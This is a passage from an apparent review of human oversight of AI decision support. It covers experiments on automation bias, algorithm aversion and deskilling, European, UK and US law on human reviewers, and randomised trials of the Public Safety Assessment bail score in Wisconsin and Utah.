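Half the images came with a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight given to the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. Right answers turned wrong in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. These wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to show that the difference was more than chance.

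Earlier research on time pressure is just as mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. The effect may depend on the task or on the kind of pressure. A pathologist or an immigration official is usually short of time because of a long queue, which may not feel the same as a countdown on each case. The West Point experiment can't show how time pressure affects reliance because everyone in it was under time pressure.

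Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI. Their weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15. This is some evidence against Benk and Miller's statement that experts are just as susceptible as other people, although it compares professionals only with one another. It fits an older finding that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed with them. But reliance fell only gradually, and the group that made the 38 reversals still consisted largely of veterans.

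Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when they used the AI, and those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara) also found that suggestions from a language model made 350 online workers more confident in labelling text, but no faster. A reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is therefore poor evidence that they checked it.

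### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice only when it agrees with what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory childcare benefits algorithm had made them wary. In the same year, Selten and colleagues reported that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations more when these confirmed their professional judgement.

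In the European Commission Joint Research Centre's study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done sums and played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

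About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI, which favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when an AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. This low rate explains why the Commission's summaries seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system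 as a fair one, which makes them sound more obedient than they were.

Even this weak influence changed who was at a disadvantage. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. A warning that the system could discriminate did not stop it from affecting their choices.

The professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. Yet Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. Both findings can be true, because people can seem to follow the AI selectively even if they give its advice and their own view fixed weights. Someone who prefers applicant A will choose A when the AI agrees,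 and will often still choose A when the AI prefers B. Selective adherence in the stricter sense means giving the AI more weight when it agrees, and the results showed no clear sign of that.

People followed a biased AI much more closely in a hiring experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white men at equal rates, but with a severely biased system, they picked the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to prefer anyone else. The Italian and German professionals, by contrast, could see differences in education, income and interview scores, and many already had views about which mattered. People may be easiest to sway when they have no strong opinion.

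### Distrust after a visible error

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when the advice is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall. A reviewer could therefore reject a decision support system's good advice for months because of one memorable failure.

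Beck and colleagues tested whether an AI's early errors change how people handle its later output. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. The result conflicts with the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour. It also conflicts with a 2021 study in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

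The task may explain the disagreement. Participants could check every figure against a table on the same screen, so they didn't need to consider the AI's track record. A judge who receives a risk score has no such table and may have to rely on the system's reputation. Some participants may also not have noticed that the first three figures were wrong.

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44% of rounds for the cadets and 45% for the public, and infer that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to take correct advice. These figures probably don't measure aversion, because they seem to count everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer, including people whose first answer was already correct. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, nearly all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, and in many of those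 the advice must have matched their first answer.

The evidence that people underuse good advice is better. Berger and colleagues' data show it, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals gave up money by ignoring good advice. But neither result shows that a past mistake caused the reluctance. People may trust themselves more than the AI.

### Falling attention when errors are rare

A reviewer who checks a very accurate system does much the same job as Bainbridge's plant operators. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected automation bias with complacency, or too little monitoring of a system that seems reliable, and explained both in terms of attention. Most research since then has linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once, though it also occurs during single tasks.

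A system's reliability can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate AI can still be safer even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors of an AI that is right 90% of the time, but only a fifth of the errors of one that is right 98% of the time. The errors that get through fall from 50 in 1,000 cases to 16. But the reviewer now catches 4 errors instead of 50, and an organisation that still expects them to catch half will overestimate its protection.

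The recent experiments provide little evidence about this effect because their AI was wrong so often. About half the West Point recommendations were wrong, as were more than half the figures that counted in Beck and colleagues' study, and the pathology AI made substantial errors on about half the images. A police analyst might see one false match in several hundred. People in these experiments may therefore have caught a larger share of errors than such an analyst would.

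### Loss of skill

Bainbridge also warned that skills fade without use. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study in more detail. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before or after the centres introduced an AI that points out growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, so the report's "6%" understates it.

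The fall may not have been a loss of skill. The study compared one three-month period with the next and did not assign anyone at random, so differences in the patients or the season could have caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar AI. They used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, this share went from 28.3% before the AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed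 significantly from those at the start. The AI had helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but there was no sign that they had learned anything lasting from it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group that never used the AI, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. Both studies measured how well doctors spot something on a screen, which is more like an analyst comparing faces than a judge weighing evidence. Neither study tested the effect of years of monitoring, which was Bainbridge's concern.

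## What the law requires of a human reviewer

In Europe, data protection law mainly governs whether a person's check of an AI's advice makes the decision a human one, while the EU's AI Act mainly governs what the reviewer must be able to do. The United States has no general equivalent of either law, but its courts, federal agencies and some states have made their own rules. Most of the duties fall on the reviewer's employer or the system's supplier, and none of them specifies what share of errors the reviewer must catch.

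### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

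A human can therefore be involved before or after the decision is made. Article 22 does not apply if a human involved beforehand really makes the decision. When a human intervenes only afterwards, the decision is still an automated one, but the intervention gives the person affected a remedy.

Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In guidelines finished in 2018, EU data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applies the computer's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

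A separate 2016 EU directive covers most police work, and its Article 11 contains a similar ban. A law can authorise exceptions, but it must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention. The Court of Justice has also required human review of automated matches in air passenger data.

### A score can be the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by using a nominal human decision-maker. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

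In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, did automatically. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score affected people significantly. Where a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, Article 22 forbids the scoring unless an exception applies, even if the person has not objected.

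The judgment also closed a gap. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court did not define "strongly". It also didn't need to decide what a bank employee would have to do to make the refusal a human decision, because it had already found an automated decision one step earlier. How often a reviewer agrees with the score can't show whether a human made the decision, because a lender who refuses 95% of low-scoring applicants may be following the score or reaching the same view from the applicants' income and debts. The Court's reasoning also concerned a three-party arrangement, so it is less certain how the ruling applies when one ministry both calculates a score and acts on it.

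The first very large penalty under Article 22 concerned a clearer case. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Complaints from 171 French drivers started the investigation, which covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the fine is the second largest under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. Since the Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions, the case does little to clarify how much human involvement would have been enough.

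### What the affected person can find out

A person subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, had not properly explained it.

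The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that they would have passed if they had lived at the same address for two more years.

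A company that considers this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

These rights belong to the person affected, not the reviewer. They can still help the reviewer indirectly, because an organisation that must explain a score has to obtain an explanation, which the reviewer could also use. But if a human really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and this right to an explanation may not either. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions, including those a human makes with its help.

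### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. An organisation may therefore let a system decide alone in many more cases, if people can challenge the result. Tighter limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as health records.

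The legislation does not define "meaningful". It requires only that anyone applying the test consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the data behind the result. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

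This requirement applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. If UK law applied to VioGén, an officer who only typed in the answers to its 35 questions would not meet the requirement.

Home Office officials who accept or reject each of IPIC's recommendations appear to meet the requirement to look at every case. Whether they meet the other requirements depends on their training, their discretion and which parts of the file they see. The draft criteria don't address Privacy International's complaint that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one.

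It is also unclear whether IPIC makes decisions in the ICO's sense. A system does not make a decision if it only applies a rule people have already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards, and the Home Office says that IPIC applies business rules. But the ICO's draft counts evaluating personal information to reach a judgement about someone as making a decision, and business rules could be complicated enough to do that.

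The ICO's criteria are reasonable if the aim is to give the affected person a human decision-maker, but a reviewer could meet all of them and still make decisions less accurate. The hypothetical reviewer who lowered accuracy from 90% to 86% had plenty of influence over the decisions.

The guidance is not yet settled. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the text was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still listed the code as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

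The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) applies the same test to British police and prosecutors, but only for decisions with an adverse effect. A force that lets a system decide alone must normally tell the person and allow them to make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It can set these safeguards aside when necessary to protect an investigation, public security or national security, among other reasons. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

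In those cases the person may never learn of the decision, so they cannot point out that the system has confused them with someone else. The official who reconsiders it may be their only protection. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so the test could become looser or stricter without a new Act.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

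Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in policing, migration and the courts. The provider, usually the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, carries out some of the oversight measures. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act has separate requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain once those requirements are met.

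The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things a system must enable its reviewers to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves abnormally. An officer using a risk score might need to know which facts the score ignores and which groups of people its developers tested it on. A compliance guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, warns that signs of a fault often do not appear on the screen where the person makes the decision.

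Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The bank and personnel staff in Gaudeul and colleagues' study knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced their choices. The guide suggests showing how uncertain the system is and adding an extra step before serious actions. Article 14 does not mention the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, which reduced accuracy more than excessive deference did in Berger and colleagues' data.

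The overseer must also interpret the output correctly. A judge who sees a score of 7 out of 10 might take it for a 70% chance of reoffending, when it may mean that the defendant falls in the seventh decile of a comparison group. According to the guide, explanations often assume knowledge that the overseer lacks. It recommends testing explanations on the people who will use them.

The reviewer must be free not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An override button can formally meet this requirement even if needing a manager's approval or having to fill in a long form discourages reviewers from using it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, merely having to type in a correction made people reject fewer of the AI's figures.

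Finally, the reviewer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. This ability is more useful for a system that acts continuously, such as a network of face-recognition cameras, than for one that produces a single score. Chiodo and colleagues call it trivial monitoring when a person can only stop the machine. They criticise both Article 14 and Article 22 for taking too little account of the differences between human-in-the-loop setups. Article 14 requires more than a stop button, but it does not specify whether the reviewer should pick the final answer or work through the case with the system.

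An inspector can easily check that a manual, a warning and an override button exist. Testing whether they make oversight effective is harder, because it means giving reviewers advice that contains known errors and counting how many they catch.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

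Suppose each of the two reviewers rejects half of the false matches and wrongly rejects a tenth of the true ones. If their errors are independent, only a quarter of the false matches get past both, but 19% of the true ones are lost. If the same resemblance fools both reviewers, the second check adds much less. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that each reviewer should form their own view, but the article does not specify whether the second may know what the first concluded.

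The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception may matter more than the rule, because these are among the fields where a false match can do most harm. Article 26 of the Act still forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded footage.

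### What the employer must provide

Under Article 26, a police force or court that deploys a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A deployer therefore cannot comply by giving the job to a junior clerk who isn't allowed to disagree with the system. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each result.

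Neither article mentions how long a reviewer should have for each case. "Support" could be read to include enough time, and the guide's extra step before serious actions would take time, but the Act sets no minimum review time and no maximum caseload. This gap matters because even a trained reviewer with full authority can do little in a few seconds.

A weaker duty applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made this change, explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

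### When and where the AI Act applies

The same regulation delayed the high-risk rules. Most of the systems discussed here fall under the Act's Annex III, whose rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. Until December 2027, a police force need not comply with Articles 14 and 26, although the GDPR and the police directive still apply. Systems already in use may have longer under the Act's grace period, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes.

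Lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because national authorities were not ready and neither were the harmonised standards, the technical documents that explain how to comply. A provider that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) objects that the delay gave the EU more time but did not fix the Act, whose demands on high-risk systems she considers excessive.

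The European Commission's *AI Act* page links to guidelines on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system. Neither set is a manual for reviewers, but the second could determine whether Article 14 applies at all. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does, but the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If VioGén's formula is as simple and fixed as its co-creator suggests, it might fall outside the Act, even though its score is just as hard for an officer to check.

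The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. Article 14 therefore does not require a human reviewer for an army's targeting software, though the laws of war require precautions in attack. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, the Act can apply if an intelligence agency lends its face-recognition system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations.

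### The United States

The best-known American ruling is *State v. Loomis*, from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge them because the company kept its formula secret, and that scores based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

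The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the scores even if he could not see how COMPAS weighted them. Judges may consider such scores, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also contain written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

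*Loomis* requires less disclosure about the tool than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but places a greater duty on the person using it. The Austrian company must submit its alleged secrets to an authority or a court, while the maker of COMPAS could keep its formula to itself. The Wisconsin judge, however, must personally give reasons for the sentence. That duty is easy to satisfy, because a judge can nearly always list other reasons after a score has already influenced the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that courts may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, a distinction that an outsider would struggle to check. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, also writing separately, considered the court's own lack of understanding of the tool a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

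An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who operate such systems, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and national security systems are exempt. A later administration can withdraw the memorandum without Congress's approval.

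State laws are narrower and sometimes more direct. A 2025 Virginia law requires the responsible official to make decisions about bail, prosecution, sentencing and parole, and allows legal challenges to any AI recommendation used in them. It does not specify how carefully the official must check the recommendation. In California, a police officer who uses AI to write a report must sign a statement that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft, so a court can see what the officer changed.

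### Who owes each duty

| Duty | Where it comes from | On whom it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | AI Act, Article 26: assign trained and competent people (from December 2027) | Employer |
| | AI Act, Article 4: support staff's AI literacy | Employer and supplier |
| | ICO draft guidance: use reviewers who understand the system | Employer |
| | US memorandum M-25-21: train operators | Employer (federal agency) |
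| Information | AI Act, Article 14: make the system's limits and output understandable (from December 2027) | Supplier, with some measures left to the employer |
| | *Loomis*: put written warnings in the sentencing report | Whoever prepares the report |
| Time | ICO draft guidance: review before the decision takes effect; no minimum time | Employer |
| | AI Act, Article 26: "necessary support", which may include time (from December 2027) | Employer |
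| Authority | AI Act, Article 14: make it possible to override the system (from December 2027) | Supplier |
| | AI Act, Article 26, and ICO draft guidance: give the reviewer authority to do so | Employer |
| | Virginia law of 2025: make the decision oneself | Reviewer (the responsible official) |
| Reasons | GDPR, Article 15, and Dun & Bradstreet: explain an automated decision | Organisation responsible for the decision, including a scoring company |
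| | AI Act, Article 86: explain the AI's role in a decision | Employer |
| | *Loomis*: state independent grounds for the sentence | Reviewer (the judge) |
| Records | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26: build in automatic logs and keep them (from December 2027) | Supplier builds, employer keeps |
| | ICO draft guidance: record the human's part in the decision | Employer |
| | California law on police reports: sign the report and keep the first draft | Reviewer signs, employer keeps |

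## Judges and parole boards deciding with risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge may have only a few minutes to decide whether the defendant goes home, has to post cash bail or stays in jail until trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score to help. The *Loomis* ruling allows Wisconsin judges to consider a score at sentencing but not to base the sentence on it, and bail judges can often ignore their scores. Courts record both the recommendation and the decision, so researchers can see how judges use this discretion, but it is much harder to tell whether they use it well.

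### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which a foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid scientists to develop. Its weights come from a regression on 750,000 observations that estimated how strongly each fact about a defendant is associated with later misconduct (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The PSA uses nine facts, eight from the criminal record plus the defendant's age, while COMPAS, the tool in *Loomis*, has hundreds of inputs. The PSA gives each fact a whole number of points and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for new criminal activity. It also has a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.

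This example uses invented points to show how a simple scale of this kind would score a 22-year-old arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for theft and one missed court date.

| Fact | Points available | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 at arrest | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | 1 |
| An earlier conviction for violence | 2 | 0 |
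| A missed court date in the past two years | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

Suppose that in past cases police rearrested 10% of released defendants with 0 to 2 points, 25% of those with 3 to 6, and 45% of those with 7 or more. The county recommends cash bail for defendants with 7 or more points, including this one. A year later, with the same record, he would have 5 points and the county would recommend release. Even in his "high-risk" group, most people were not rearrested. The judge may also learn something the scale leaves out, for example that he missed court because he was in hospital.

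The line at 7 points is a choice, and a county that tolerated more risk could draw it at 8 without changing any of the predicted percentages. With the PSA, each jurisdiction makes this choice in its own "decision-making framework", which turns the scores into a recommendation. Judges may see the result on a grid coloured from green (least restrictive) to red, as *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes. The predicted outcome "new criminal activity" counts only new arrests or citations, so it depends partly on where the police are looking.

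What judges know beyond the risk score varies from place to place. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, judges generally decide before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. They work from a report that includes facts the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless. In about 8% of cases, a pretrial officer also suggests overriding the algorithm, nearly always to detain the defendant.

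### The outcome nobody sees

A judge can find out whether a released defendant comes back to court, but never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains the other 30. If police rearrest 10 of those released, those 10 releases were mistakes, at least in hindsight. But anywhere from 0 to 30 of the detentions could also have been mistakes, because no one can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. An organisation can count how many overrides were right when it later learns the true answers, but that isn't possible when a judge detains someone despite a recommendation to release.

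An experiment can get round part of the problem by showing the judge the score in a random half of cases. Suppose that in every 100 cases without the score, the judge releases 60 people who stay out of trouble and 15 who are arrested again. With the score, the figures are 57 and 13. Nobody knows how many of the remaining defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released, but because the cases were split at random, the number of such people overall should be about the same in both groups. Releasing three fewer of them with the score must therefore mean that three more faced bail or jail needlessly. Since the score also prevented two mistaken releases, the net effect is one more error per 100 cases. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

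### The same score in Wisconsin and Utah

Harvard-led researchers have run such experiments with the PSA in several places. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee gave the judge a printout of the PSA if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest analysis, covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

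*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there decided online without a hearing, based on the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and any criminal history they looked up. The table shows the share of cases in each trial in which the judge and the PSA agreed.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Dane, PSA hidden | Dane, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
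|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA release, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA cash bail, judge release | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made harsher recommendations than the judge's decisions in Dane County and much more lenient ones than judges' decisions in Utah. Seeing the PSA increased judges' agreement with it by about the same amount in both places, 5.6 percentage points in Dane County and 6 in Utah. Most disagreement remained. When the PSA recommended release, Utah judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and in 72% if they could see it.

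In Dane County, the PSA did not significantly change how often the judge was right about new criminal activity. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail also hardly changed, at about 25% with or without the PSA. The PSA seems to have changed which defendants had to post bail more than how many did.

The PSA is harder to judge on its own because it did not make the decisions in any group. Outcomes are missing for people whom it would have released but the judge did not, 9.4% of cases when the judge decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had. Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA automatically would have led to clearly more needless cash bail than the judge imposed.

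They conclude that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge, but for new crime in general this is clear only if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested. If the two errors count equally, the comparison is inconclusive for defendants as a whole, although the PSA did significantly worse for non-white defendants. In the 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the judge on violent crime, partly because only 5% of cases led to a new arrest for violence, so nearly all cash bail looks needless by that measure.

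The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It also chose needless bail more often than the judge did, though this result is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger. The best rule the researchers found was to show the judge the PSA only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was set, which would reduce the judge's error rate by about one percentage point. All these results come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

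The Utah analysis handles the missing outcomes differently. It compares defendants who look alike on paper but received different decisions, and assumes that nothing else about them affected both the decision and the outcome. This assumption is more plausible than usual because the researchers obtained the files that the judges had seen, including the officers' statements, and there was no hearing at which a judge could have noticed anything more. It could still be wrong, for example if a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case and knew something that the files did not show. The Dane County comparison did not need this assumption.

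Imai and colleagues found no single answer to whether judges decided better with the PSA. Judges who saw it released more people, so their decisions look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself.

Imai and colleagues also object to risk scores in general. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Two defendants may both have a 40% risk of rearrest. If bail would prevent the new offence in one case and only delay it in the other, only the first case gives the judge a reason to impose it. Bail can even cause the rearrest of someone who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble. They propose a "triage score" that would account for the outcome under each possible decision. They have worked out the mathematics for evaluating such a score but have not built one for courts to use.

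### The few judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. The city they studied had about 60 bail judges. Between 2016 and 2020, these judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and more than half of its recommendations to detain them. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so their overrides are easier to assess than those at sentencing, where a judge may have other aims.

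A judge can keep defendants' misconduct low by detaining nearly everyone, so the study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm "releases" the 80% with the lowest risk scores. But the judge detained some of those people, so the study cannot observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released.

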